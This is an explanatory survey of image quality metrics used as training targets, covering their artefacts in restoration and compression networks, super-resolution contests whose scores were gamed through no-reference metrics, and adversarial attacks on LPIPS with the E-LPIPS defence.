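With the metrics that failed, optimisation recovered more of the photograph when it started from the JPEG copy than from noise. The JPEG copy already had roughly the right brightness in each area, so it supplied information that the metrics' features lacked. A metric can therefore appear to work well as a target if the optimiser starts close to a good picture.

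Injectivity guarantees only that no image except the original gets a perfect score. A network that sharpens or enlarges a photograph normally can't reach that score, because its input lacks some of the original's detail. The result then depends on how the metric ranks imperfect images, which injectivity doesn't determine.

### Forty-four networks and 25 viewers

For the main experiment, Ding and colleagues kept ten of the 17 metrics and added mean absolute error, or MAE, the average size of the pixel errors. They trained one network per metric for each of four tasks:

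- removing heavy noise
- sharpening photographs with an unknown motion blur
- enlarging photographs fourfold
- compressing photographs to at most 0.25 bits per pixel

Each of the 44 networks was trained first on mean absolute error (MAE) and then on its assigned metric, partly because several metrics gave poor results when training started from random weights.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers scored every network with every metric on 20 new photographs. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric had the best average score on that metric. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE. Failed training alone therefore could not explain poor pictures.

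Then 25 people compared the pictures in pairs, with the original shown between them. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs. MS-SSIM and MAE produced the best networks for removing noise, while LPIPS and DISTS produced the best ones for the other three tasks. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that smooth pictures do well when the problem is noise, but the other tasks require a network to fill in missing texture, which LPIPS and DISTS represent explicitly.

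MS-SSIM's advantage over MAE was not statistically significant in any task, although MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better on the standard databases. Many of the more elaborate metrics produced worse networks than MAE did.

GMSD and LPIPS show how poorly results on the standard databases predicted agreement with viewers in the new experiment. On TID2013, a database of 3,000 distorted images, GMSD's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.82 and LPIPS's was 0.67. On the experiment's pairs of denoised pictures, GMSD agreed with only 41.7% of the viewers' votes, which is worse than guessing, while LPIPS agreed with 65.7%. In the other tasks, LPIPS agreed with 77% to 83% of votes.

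For each task, Ding and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between each metric's ordering of the eleven networks and the viewers' ordering. LPIPS and DISTS had correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 on every task except denoising. Of the 36 correlations for the other nine metrics, 33 were below 0.5.

A metric's high opinion of its own network can't fully explain correlations that low. Suppose a metric puts its own network first, viewers put it last, and the two agree about the order of the other ten. One network is then ten places off and each of the others is one place off, so

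ρ = 1 − 6 · (10² + 10 · 1²) / (11 · 120) = 0.5

Correlations below 0.5 mean that a metric also misranked networks trained on other metrics. With only eleven networks, each correlation is imprecise, but the pattern held across nearly all the metrics and tasks. Checking a network with a second metric may therefore help little if both metrics have similar weaknesses.

### Each metric's typical damage

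The damage differed from metric to metric, and Ding and colleagues could often trace it to the metric's design.

| Training metric | Typical artefact | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | An average of the possible pictures is the safest answer |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing | They depend heavily on the strength of local brightness changes |
| MAD | White dots | Its statistics leave out much of the structure of natural images |
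| VIF | Over-enhanced contrast | It normalises by the original's statistics alone |
| GMSD | Dark pictures | It ignores brightness |
| MS-SSIM, NLPD | Colour errors | Their designers made them for greyscale images |

Blur is the only one of these that doesn't depend on a blind spot. Suppose that, given the input, a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100. Guessing either value gives an expected squared error of 5,000, because the guess is off by 100 half the time. Guessing 50 always gives an error of 2,500. A network trained on squared error will therefore output 50, and doing so along a whole edge makes the edge grey and soft. Ding and colleagues think that MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD encourage similarly cautious outputs. Viewers would rather have a sharp edge, even though its expected squared error is higher.

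Ringing comes from blind spots in the metrics. FSIM and VSI combine the strength of brightness changes with other information, but evidently not enough, so a network can still get a good score by producing ripples whose local changes resemble the original's. MAD, which compares image statistics after applying a set of filters, gave good scores to images with white dots because the dots barely changed those statistics. Ding and colleagues describe such pictures as the reverse of the best-known adversarial inputs, whose changes are too small for people to see.

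Networks trained on VIF, one of VMAF's components, exaggerated local contrast. People had already exploited the same weakness with sharpening filters. Ding and colleagues suggest fixing this by including the processed image's own statistics in the normalisation, as SSIM does. Netflix's simpler fix to the same formula is to cap the gain.

Networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS had faults too. When denoising, they sometimes left noise in smooth areas, probably because it resembled texture. In super-resolution, those trained on DISTS could produce convincing detail that differed from the detail in the original.

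A later experiment also suggests that injectivity is not enough. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six metrics on the injective design of DISTS, each using features from a different network. The metric whose network had random weights came last on every benchmark of human ratings. The researchers trained a super-resolution model on each metric and scored its images with four no-reference metrics. The original photographs averaged 64.4 on those four metrics.

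Training on the random network gave an average of 58.0, close to the 59.4 from a trained network of the same type and far better than the 42.0 from CLIP's image network. Training on absolute error alone gave 52.0, so CLIP's features were a worse training target than plain pixel differences.

The researchers then added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the model's pictures from real photographs and the model learns to prevent this. The five metrics with trained networks now scored within half a point of each other, at about 62, while the one with a random network scored 55.7. The adversarial term seems to have removed most of the artefacts that had made the metrics' scores differ.

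These results are weaker because no people rated the pictures. Training on CLIP's features combined with absolute error produced pictures that scored 66.1 on LIQE, a no-reference metric. That was the highest LIQE score for any of the six metrics, but the same pictures ranked last or second to last on the other three no-reference metrics. LIQE is itself built on CLIP, so the score may be high because the model was trained to match CLIP's features.

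### Codecs trained on MS-SSIM

Developers of learned image codecs began training on MS-SSIM in the late 2010s and reported that their codecs beat conventional formats on that metric. In *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression*, Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha (2019) tested whether people also judged such codecs better. They trained two learned codecs on MS-SSIM, one designed by Mentzer and colleagues and one by Ballé and colleagues, and compared them with JPEG 2000 and BPG, which uses the still-image part of H.265. Online workers saw the original with two compressed versions and chose the one closer to it, with an optional magnifying glass. The test used 143 images at four bitrates and collected 17,160 judgements.

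On Kodak, a standard set of 24 photographs, Mentzer's codec had the highest MS-SSIM at every bitrate, and Ballé's codec also scored above both conventional formats from about 0.3 bits per pixel. But viewers ranked BPG first on far more images than any other codec, and Ballé's came first on none. In one example, lettering that was clear in both conventional formats was hard to read in the learned codecs' output.

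The researchers counted how many images each codec won, so a codec that came a close second on every image would score zero. When they left BPG out, Mentzer's codec won the most images at low bitrates and JPEG 2000 won the most at higher ones. Training on MS-SSIM had therefore not ruined the pictures, although the metric had exaggerated how good they were.

In a companion paper, *Deep Perceptual Compression* (2019), the same researchers modified Mentzer's design and trained it on LPIPS and MS-SSIM together. Viewers rated the new codec about as good as BPG, and better at 0.37 bits per pixel. Of the five codecs tested, Mentzer's original came fourth on the Kodak images and Ballé's came last. Most of the improvement probably came from LPIPS, but the researchers also changed part of the decoder to avoid checkerboard patterns.

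In *Learning End-to-End Lossy Image Compression*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the exaggeration depends on the training metric. They compared codecs trained on MS-SSIM with codecs trained on squared error, and used the distance between features of a recognition network as a separate measure of damage. The codecs trained on MS-SSIM had more damage when the two groups were matched on MS-SSIM, and the codecs trained on squared error had more when they were matched on PSNR.

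Suppose a photo service saves each picture at the lowest bitrate that reaches an MS-SSIM of 0.98. If it switches to a codec trained on MS-SSIM, its files may shrink, but its pictures may look worse at the same score. Hu and colleagues also found that, among codecs trained on MS-SSIM, those that scored better for their bitrate tended to damage pictures more at a given MS-SSIM. However, they measured this damage with a separate metric rather than a panel of viewers.

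The codecs in the viewer tests differed in design as well as training metric, so none of these comparisons shows which metric is best to train on. In *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance*, Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023) changed only the metric. They fine-tuned one codec on nine metrics at three bitrates, and 120 online workers compared the results on six images.

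DISTS and MS-SSIM were generally the best. MS-SSIM won on five of the six images at 0.4 bits per pixel, and squared error was often a close second. But the results depended on the image. At 0.1 bits per pixel, MS-SSIM gave a woman's face an unnatural skin colour and received only 8% of the votes for that image. DISTS preserved the face well but produced ringing on a photograph of a church, where MS-SSIM did best. NLPD and GMSD shifted colours and lowered contrast at every bitrate, much as they had for Ding and colleagues.

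Mohammadi and Ascenso criticise the compression experiment by Ding and colleagues because it left the bitrate out of the training objective. Ding and colleagues only capped the bitrate, to avoid retuning the balance between bitrate and distortion for every metric. A codec trained that way is not rewarded for saving bits in one place to use them in another, which is much of what a real codec does. This may partly explain why LPIPS did so well in the earlier experiment and less well in the later one. DISTS was among the best in both.

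The good result for MS-SSIM is compatible with the poor results of the 2019 codecs. Training a codec on MS-SSIM can make its output look better than training it on squared error would, but its MS-SSIM score is then no longer a fair way to compare it with codecs trained on something else.

### JPEG AI and the newer metrics

A codec can also score too high on metrics it wasn't trained on. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that metrics that match viewers' judgments well on conventional codecs often fail on learned ones, especially in textures.

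Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, examined this for JPEG AI, the first international standard for a learned image codec. They compressed five source images at ten bitrates each and collected 96,200 responses from 459 people, who compared two compressed versions with the original each time. For many of the comparisons, the researchers made small errors visible by enlarging the images, doubling the errors and flickering between copy and original ten times a second. They then converted the responses to a scale of just noticeable differences. When two images are one unit apart on this scale, people correctly pick the more damaged one 75% of the time.

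Jenadeleh and colleagues then tested 15 full-reference metrics on these 50 JPEG AI images and on 250 images from five conventional codecs. Most of the metrics gave JPEG AI images better scores than conventionally compressed images that looked equally good to people. They suggest that the metrics' designers did not have the artefacts of learned codecs in mind. Overtraining on a single metric seems a less likely explanation, since most of the 15 were affected.

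| Metric | Rank correlation with viewers, all codecs | Rank correlation with viewers, JPEG AI only |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| VMAF | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| VMAF NEG | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| CVVDP | 0.961 | 0.843 |

The best metric overall was CVVDP, a detailed model of how well human vision detects contrast and colour. On JPEG AI alone, it fell behind several simpler metrics, and VMAF NEG came first.

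A high correlation within one codec does not rule out a bias in its favour. If a metric gave every JPEG AI image ten extra points, their order and the correlation would stay the same, but JPEG AI would beat other codecs more often than it should. VMAF NEG is therefore a good guide to which of two JPEG AI files looks better, but it is less reliable for comparing JPEG AI with other formats. Fingscheidt and colleagues also trained decoders on VMAF NEG, and the resulting pictures were full of lines and checkerboards, so its success here is little evidence of its value as a training target.

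CVVDP is similar in this respect. In *HoOPOE*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it to optimise images for holographic displays, which build a picture from laser light and suffer from speckle, a grainy kind of noise. The image optimised for CVVDP scored more than one unit higher on that metric than an image optimised for a simpler measure of their own. A gap of that size corresponds to at least 75% of viewers preferring the higher-scoring image, but the researchers, judging by eye, thought it looked clearly worse. They did not include the images optimised for CVVDP in their main viewer test.

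From different starting points, the optimiser produced different images with similarly good CVVDP scores, so the problem was not a poor search. The researchers concluded that CVVDP consistently gives certain images inaccurate scores, and that the optimiser finds these images because it can change millions of pixels.

They then used CVVDP for a much smaller task, choosing the 12 main weights in their own measure. This measure is a weighted squared error, with one main weight for each combination of three colour channels and four levels of detail. They tried 1,300 settings of these weights, optimised holograms with each, and scored the results with CVVDP. Viewers preferred the holograms made with the weights to those made with unweighted squared error in the same colour space. The complete measure adds flicker weights, which people chose, and on average viewers preferred its results to those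 of the next best method 68% of the time.

The search could adjust only 12 numbers, so it had little chance of reaching the images that CVVDP scores incorrectly. Ding and colleagues similarly wrote in 2020 that metrics with surjective mappings could still help tune an algorithm's settings within a limited range.

Other researchers have used human ratings to choose the training target itself. In *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Özyılkan and Chen (2026) did this for a method that reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Its usual training target combines pixel-level errors and gives blurry results. They tried a range of alternatives and collected 39,320 pairwise ratings. A modified form of Wasserstein distortion did best. It compares the statistics of small regions, so it doesn't require every detail to be in exactly the right place.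 Raters preferred its results 2.3 times as often as those from the usual target.

Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues instead combined several targets to train Apple's image codec PICO. In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026), they describe training it first on squared error alone and then on a weighted sum of squared error, LPIPS, MS-SSIM and an adversarial term. In their experience, the adversarial term makes pictures much more realistic but also invents details when used without the other terms. They argue that the mixture helps because the codec can no longer exploit the weaknesses of a single measure.

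Even with this mixture, small text became unreadable and the colours of neighbouring tiles didn't match. The colour mismatch arose because PICO processes a picture in squares and the perceptual and adversarial terms are largely insensitive to slow changes of colour. The researchers added a term for each problem. The text term penalises pixel errors heavily where a detector finds text, and weakens the adversarial term. The colour term penalises errors at several resolutions. Each roughly halved the error it was meant to reduce.

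In a viewer test with 74,925 comparisons by 610 people, PICO matched the quality of JPEG AI and the leading conventional codecs using less than half, and as little as a third, of their bits. The researchers report that PSNR reflected these judgements poorly. The test compared complete codecs, and PICO also has a new network design, so we can't tell from it how much of the saving came from the mixture of targets.

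## Why did super-resolution contests start scoring fidelity and realism separately?

A network that enlarges a photograph fourfold in each direction produces sixteen pixels for every one it receives. Many different originals shrink to the same small picture, so the small picture isn't enough to identify the right one, and the network's output depends on the metric it was trained to optimize.

Suppose the picture contains a fence with fine stripes, and one row of the original is equally likely to be A (40, 160, 40, 160) or B (160, 40, 160, 40). Both rows average 100, so they shrink to the same grey pixel. As with a single uncertain pixel, the average gives the lowest expected squared error. Guessing 100 everywhere is always off by 60, for a squared error of 3,600. Guessing A is off by 120 half the time, for an average squared error of 7,200. A network trained for PSNR therefore loses the stripes.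 If A had a probability of 60%, the best guess would be the weighted average, 88, 112, 88, 112, which is a faint copy of A.

Networks trained on MS-SSIM blur too, as Ding and colleagues found, but many researchers assumed that a better full-reference metric would remove the blur.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no full-reference metric can fully solve the problem. Let X be the original, Y the degraded picture that the network receives, and Z the picture it returns. Distortion is the average of Δ(X, Z), where Δ is any full-reference measure that equals zero for a perfect copy. Perceptual quality is

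d(p_X, p_Z)

where p_X is the distribution of real pictures, p_Z is the distribution of restored ones, and d is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Lower is better, and zero means that the restored pictures are statistically identical to real ones. This describes a whole collection of pictures, and it doesn't depend on whether each picture matches its own original.

The definition corresponds to a test in which an observer judges whether a picture is real or restored. If d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½ · d(p_X, p_Z). Three ways of restoring the fence patch compare as follows.

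| Answer | Expected squared error | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always flat grey | 3,600 | 100% |
| Always A | 7,200 | 75% |
| A or B at random | 7,200 | 50% |

Flat grey is the most accurate answer, but the observer always spots it because no real patch is flat grey. The random choice is half as accurate, but nobody can distinguish its results from real fences.

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic the results can be if the average distortion may not exceed D:

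P(D) = min d(p_X, p_Z) subject to E[Δ(X, Z)] ≤ D

P(D) is the minimum over every possible restoration method. It can't rise as D grows, because a looser limit still allows all the earlier methods. For the usual choices of d, the curve is also convex, because two methods can be mixed by tossing a coin for each picture to decide which one to use. The distortion is then the average of the two methods' distortions, and d is at most the average of their two values. For the fence, P(D) is the straight line 2 − D/3,600 between the two error levels in the table. In general the curve is steepest where distortion is lowest, so the last small gains in PSNR require the largest loss of realism.

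The result holds for every Δ. For each input, a full-reference metric normally has one best answer, which depends on the probabilities of the possible originals, and a perfectly trained network always returns that answer. If the metric rewards only exact matches and A has a probability of 60%, the network always returns A and never B, even though B makes up 40% of the real patches. The outputs for other inputs could restore the right proportions by coincidence, but Blau and Michaeli proved that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of pictures can make them wrong again. Some metrics, such as distances between network features, can have several equally good answers. When they do, at least one of those answers has the wrong statistics but scores as well as the others.

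Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this with noisy pictures, about one in eleven of them blank and the rest handwritten digits. Minimising squared error gave blurred digits. Choosing the single most probable picture avoided blur, but more of the results were blank as the noise increased, presumably because the blanks were identical, which made blank the most common single picture.

Unlike GMSD's insensitivity to brightness, blur is therefore a problem that a better metric could not remove. Blau and Michaeli found the tradeoff between fidelity and realism milder for measures that capture what a picture shows. For squared error, picking a candidate at random according to the true probabilities gives perfect realism at exactly twice the minimum error, so perfect realism never has to lower PSNR by more than about 3 decibels.

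The same conflict affects compression. Yang and colleagues note that every distortion measure will cause artefacts on some data unless the codec reproduces its input perfectly. Blau and Michaeli later added the bitrate to their analysis. According to *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), the extended version gives the lowest possible distortion when both the bitrate and the difference between the two distributions are limited.

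Blau and Michaeli compared the theory with existing methods by plotting the NIQE scores of 16 super-resolution algorithms against each of six full-reference measures. No algorithm had both very low distortion and a very good NIQE score in any plot. Among the algorithms that came closest, those with lower distortion had worse NIQE scores. Blau and Michaeli recommended reporting one full-reference and one no-reference score for every algorithm.

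### A contest with a limit on error

The PIRM contest of 2018 put this recommendation into practice. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*, describe how 21 teams enlarged 100 test images fourfold without access to the originals. The organisers measured realism with a perceptual index

PI = ((10 − Ma) + NIQE) / 2

Ma is a learned no-reference metric designed for super-resolution. A higher Ma or a lower NIQE indicates better quality and reduces PI, so a lower PI is better. An image with a Ma of 8.5 and a NIQE of 3 has a PI of 2.25.

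The teams competed for the lowest PI with root mean squared error (RMSE) capped at 11.5, 12.5 or 16 brightness levels, which correspond to PSNRs of about 26.9, 26.2 and 24.0 decibels. The best PI was 2.71 under the lowest cap, 2.20 under the middle one and 1.98 under the highest. At the high end of this range, extra error lowered PI very little. One team reached a PI of 2.04 at an RMSE of 13.2, while the winner, ESRGAN, reached 1.98 at 15.3.

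Without the ceilings, an entry could have returned an unrelated photograph and scored very well on PI. The RMSE between two unrelated photographs with the same average brightness, each with a standard deviation of 50 levels, is about 71, more than four times the highest ceiling. But a limit on average error can't prevent large mistakes in small areas. On a picture of a building, entries under the highest ceiling distorted the structure, and raters preferred EDSR, an older network trained for accuracy.

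Thirty-five people then rated the ten top entries and two older methods on a scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". The methods that were more accurate by RMSE and SSIM looked less real to them. The theory predicts this reversal for methods near the limit of what is possible, as these entries were. The raters also never saw the originals, so they couldn't judge accuracy. The result is therefore evidence against using RMSE to measure realism, but not against using it to measure accuracy.

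PI had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the mean ratings of the ten top entries. Blau and colleagues took this as support for the index but noted that it did not reliably order the entries under the same ceiling. The overall correlation can be high even when a metric fails to order entries within a group. If ten entries fall into groups of three, three and four, and a metric ranks the groups correctly but orders the entries within each group at random, Spearman's formula still gives 0.89 on average.

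LPIPS also matched the raters' ranking well over the whole set, but among methods with an average rating above 2.3, only NIQE and PI still did. With so few methods, these correlations are imprecise, but the main purpose of a contest metric is to choose among the best methods.

### Training a network to lower NIQE

NIQE relies on hand-designed statistics, and its standard software gave no usable gradient, so in 2018 it was hard to train on directly. In *RankSRGAN*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) enlarged thousands of images with three existing networks, used NIQE to rank the results in pairs, and trained a fourth network, the Ranker, to reproduce the rankings. The Ranker did provide a usable gradient, so they could add its score to the usual training target of a super-resolution network called SRGAN.

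On the PIRM test images, average NIQE improved from 2.71 to 2.51, ahead of ESRGAN's 2.56, while PSNR stayed at about 25.6 decibels. Thirty participants in a user study also preferred the new network's images to those of SRGAN and ESRGAN, so training at this strength seems to have made a real improvement.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored the original photographs with NIQE, and some scored worse than SRGAN's versions of them. This suggests that a network that keeps lowering NIQE will eventually move away from real photographs. They also trained a Ranker with the originals replacing ESRGAN's pictures as one of its three sources. The resulting network had a slightly worse NIQE, 2.58, but its PSNR was 0.4 decibels higher.

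### Human ratings of restored images

The standard databases of human ratings included images with blur, noise and compression, but none from adversarially trained networks (GANs), which invent details. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, collected 1.13 million judgements on 29,000 images, including the output of 19 GAN-based algorithms. They scored the images with the Elo system from chess, which uses the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale and updates the scores after every vote. An image rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of being chosen over it.

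The table gives rank correlations with these ratings for two kinds of super-resolution network.

| Metric | Networks trained for PSNR | GAN-based networks |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| NIQE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| PI | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Every metric did worse on the GAN-based networks, where PI's correlation with human ratings was only 0.02, compared with 0.83 in the PIRM contest. The main reason for the drop is probably that PIRM's raters judged whether a picture looked real, while PIPAL's judged how close it was to the original, which a no-reference metric like PI can't measure. The PIRM figure was also calculated from averages over whole methods, including blurry ones, whereas the PIPAL figure comes from single images made by GANs.

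The two studies also differ on RankSRGAN. In PIPAL it had a much better (lower) PI than ESRGAN, 2.56 against 3.22, but a slightly lower human score, 1518 against 1534. A 16-point gap means people would choose ESRGAN about 52% of the time, so viewers judged the two networks' images about equally close to the original despite the difference in PI. By comparison, SRGAN scored 47 points higher than EDSR even though its PSNR was 2.6 decibels lower, so even people who were judging similarity preferred the sharper picture.

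Gu and colleagues attributed part of the full-reference metrics' poor performance to their sensitivity to small shifts. People hardly notice when a texture moves by a pixel, but most metrics penalise it. Replacing the shift-sensitive steps in LPIPS raised its correlation on GAN output from 0.49 to 0.51, so most of the problem remained.

NTIRE, an annual workshop on image restoration, then used PIPAL for contests between metrics. *NTIRE 2021 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (2021) lists coping with GAN distortions as a main aim, and the contest used different original images for training and testing. The 2022 contest added a track for no-reference metrics. *NTIRE 2022 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all of the 15 final entries beat the existing metrics. According to one entrant's paper, *Image Quality Assessment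 with Gradient Siamese Network* (2022), the contest score was the sum of a metric's linear and rank correlations with human ratings.

A high correlation doesn't make a metric safe to optimise, as Gu and colleagues had shown in the PIPAL paper. They started from an ESRGAN picture and improved one metric at a time while holding PSNR constant. The pictures that scored best on LPIPS and DISTS had serious artefacts, even though these were among the better metrics on GAN output.

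### Contests scored on six metrics

NTIRE's own super-resolution contest ranked entries by PSNR until 2025, when it added a perceptual track. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*, give the formula:

Score = (1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + max(0, (10 − NIQE)/10)

The last four terms come from no-reference metrics. MANIQA and MUSIQ are networks fitted to human ratings, and CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to compare a picture with short descriptions of good and bad photographs. The track did not cap error as PIRM did, and relied on LPIPS and DISTS to keep entries close to the original.

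They had little effect on the winner. The winning team, SNUCV, trained its network partly to move each picture's CLIP embedding towards the words "Good photo" and away from "Bad photo". Its PSNR was 22.5 decibels, equivalent to an RMSE of about 19. That RMSE would have exceeded even PIRM's highest limit, although the test images were different. The table compares SNUCV's score with that of SamsungAICamera, which won the PSNR track.

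| Part of the score | PSNR winner | Perceptual winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − LPIPS | 0.832 | 0.789 | −0.043 |
| 1 − DISTS | 0.907 | 0.892 | −0.015 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.493 | 0.754 | +0.261 |
| MANIQA | 0.357 | 0.494 | +0.137 |
| MUSIQ/100 | 0.621 | 0.715 | +0.094 |
| (10 − NIQE)/10 | 0.559 | 0.704 | +0.145 |
| Total | 3.769 | 4.347 | +0.578 |

SNUCV trailed on both metrics that compare the output with the original image, so its whole lead came from the four that don't. CLIP-IQA, which closely resembles one of SNUCV's training targets, contributed the most to that lead. Some of the gain may be real, since a network trained for PSNR produces blurry images, but the contest ranked entries by automatic scores alone, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain is real.

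*The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top three teams in the perceptual track all trained on metrics from the formula or close substitutes for them. SamsungAICamera, which won both tracks, used all six, with a differentiable approximation of NIQE. Its perceptual score rose from 3.77 in 2025 to 4.79 in 2026, and the no-reference terms accounted for 95% of the increase. The results table lists this score in the same row as a PSNR of 33.7 decibels, the highest in the contest. If both numbers come from the same images, much of the increase was probably due to changes too small to affect PSNR, since a large gain in realism would normally reduce accuracy.

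HONORAICamera, which came third, openly gamed the score by adding a CLIP term to its training to raise CLIP-IQA. The team reported that the term can create false textures and fine artefacts, and that pictures look more natural without it.

A related contest for phones used the same six metrics and also rewarded speed. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) gives the final score as 2^Score · Speedup^0.2. Gaining one point of perceptual score doubles the final score, as does making the network 32 times as fast. This formula gives teams a strong incentive to work on the metrics first.

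### Super-resolution tuned with a reward

Researchers have also begun to tune super-resolution networks with the methods used for text-to-image models. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-IQA as the reward for three diffusion-based networks and tested them on four sets of photographs. CLIP-IQA rose in all 12 combinations of network and photo set, while MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE fell. LPIPS got worse in all six combinations where they measured it. The pictures had local artefacts and a painted look.

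The changes were mostly small. For one network, MUSIQ fell from 65.0 to 63.5 on one set while CLIP-IQA rose from 0.548 to 0.562. But the changes always went in the same direction, which makes this a clear case of reward hacking. Even LIQE fell, although it uses CLIP, as the reward does.

For one of the networks, Liu and colleagues compared ReFL with two methods that don't use the reward's gradient: DPO, which learns from pairs of images ranked by the reward, and GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning behind Flow-GRPO. The MANIQA score fell from 0.632 to 0.615 with ReFL, 0.608 with DPO and 0.602 with GRPO, so withholding the gradient did not prevent reward hacking in this network.

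Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single overall score, which barely changes when only part of an image is damaged. They extended CLIP-IQA to map defects across the image and trained it on original images with patches of super-resolution output pasted in. Tuning a super-resolution network with this model as the reward improved the other metrics as well. People preferred the tuned network's images to the untuned network's 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% for fidelity.

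*RealSR-R1* (2025) also reports better results in user studies after training with GRPO, using several rewards that cover the damage in the input, the content of the picture and the quality of the output. One of these rewards requires knowing exactly how the training images were degraded. Researchers know this when they degrade good photographs themselves, but they rarely know it for real low-quality photographs.

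## Why can nearly invisible changes fool learned metrics?

A careful viewer can spot sharpening, ringing and false textures. Changes that viewers can hardly see can also greatly alter the score of a metric built on a neural network. Researchers call pictures with such changes adversarial examples.

### How small changes add up

A metric's gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. To raise the score, an attacker makes small increases to the values with positive entries and small decreases to those with negative ones. Each adjustment has a tiny effect on the score, but an image has so many pixel values that these effects can add up to a large change.

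Suppose a metric with scores from 0 to 100 is a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 512 × 384 colour image. Counting red, green and blue separately, there are 589,824 values. Each weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001 points per brightness level. Changing one value by 100 levels moves the score by only 0.01 points. But changing every value by one level, each in the direction that increases the score, raises it by 589,824 × 0.0001, or about 59 points.

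A change of one level out of 255 is normally invisible, and the altered image has a PSNR of 48 decibels. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, which is 768 here, so random noise would move the score by only about 0.08 points. Rating databases contain plenty of noise, but it almost never lines up with a metric's weights by chance, which helps explain why these databases don't reveal the problem.

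A real network is not a weighted sum, but over short distances it behaves much like one. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

where f is the metric and ε is the change made to every pixel value. Stronger versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. PSNR offers no such shortcut, because the only way to raise it is to bring the pixels closer to the original.

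### Two ways to break LPIPS

*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) sets two conditions for a similarity metric, both of which LPIPS failed. The distance between two images should be large when people see a large difference, and small when they find the images similar.

To break the first, they changed a photograph towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. Across 30 photographs, the changed versions were about 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were, measured by pixel differences, and some looked very different from the originals.

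Researchers searched for small pixel changes that would produce the largest possible LPIPS distance from the original photographs. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but their average LPIPS distance was 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs in the set.

So LPIPS is too sensitive to some changes and nearly blind to others. For a small change v, its distance from the original is approximately

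½ vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H show how strongly the distance responds to changes in different directions. In its most sensitive direction, LPIPS responded 4,540 times as strongly as it did on average. In its least sensitive direction, which Kettunen and colleagues computed on smaller images, it responded about six millionths as strongly.

### Averaging over random transformations

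Their repair, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over random transformations T:

d(x, y) = E[LPIPS(T(x), T(y))]

Each T applies the same random combination of simple changes to both images. It can shift them by up to seven pixels, flip them, reorder or dim their colour channels, and shrink them by a factor of up to eight.

The linear example shows why shifting helps. An attack pattern works only while each pixel change lines up with a weight of the right sign. Shifts of zero to seven pixels in each direction give 64 possible positions. If the weights at different positions are unrelated, averaging over all 64 shrinks them to about a tenth of their size, and the best one-level pattern raises the score by about 6 points instead of 59. Averaging does not weaken the effect of a change that the metric detects equally well in every position.

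E-LPIPS also compares the images at the input pixels and at every convolutional layer. It randomly switches off 1% of the network's activations (dropout) and replaces max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group, with average pooling. For example, if the 4 in a group of 3, 9, 4 and 2 becomes an 8, the largest value is still 9, so max pooling hides the change, but the average rises from 4.5 to 5.5.

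Kettunen and colleagues added these parts one after another and repeated the first attack each time.

| Version of the metric | Pixel distance the attack reached (noisy copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, flips and rotations | 10.8 |
| With colour changes | 6.3 |
| With several scales | 4.6 |
| With dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

In the second attack, the distance fell from 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs to 0.63 times that average. Both attacks used gradients computed through the random transformations, so they took the defence into account.

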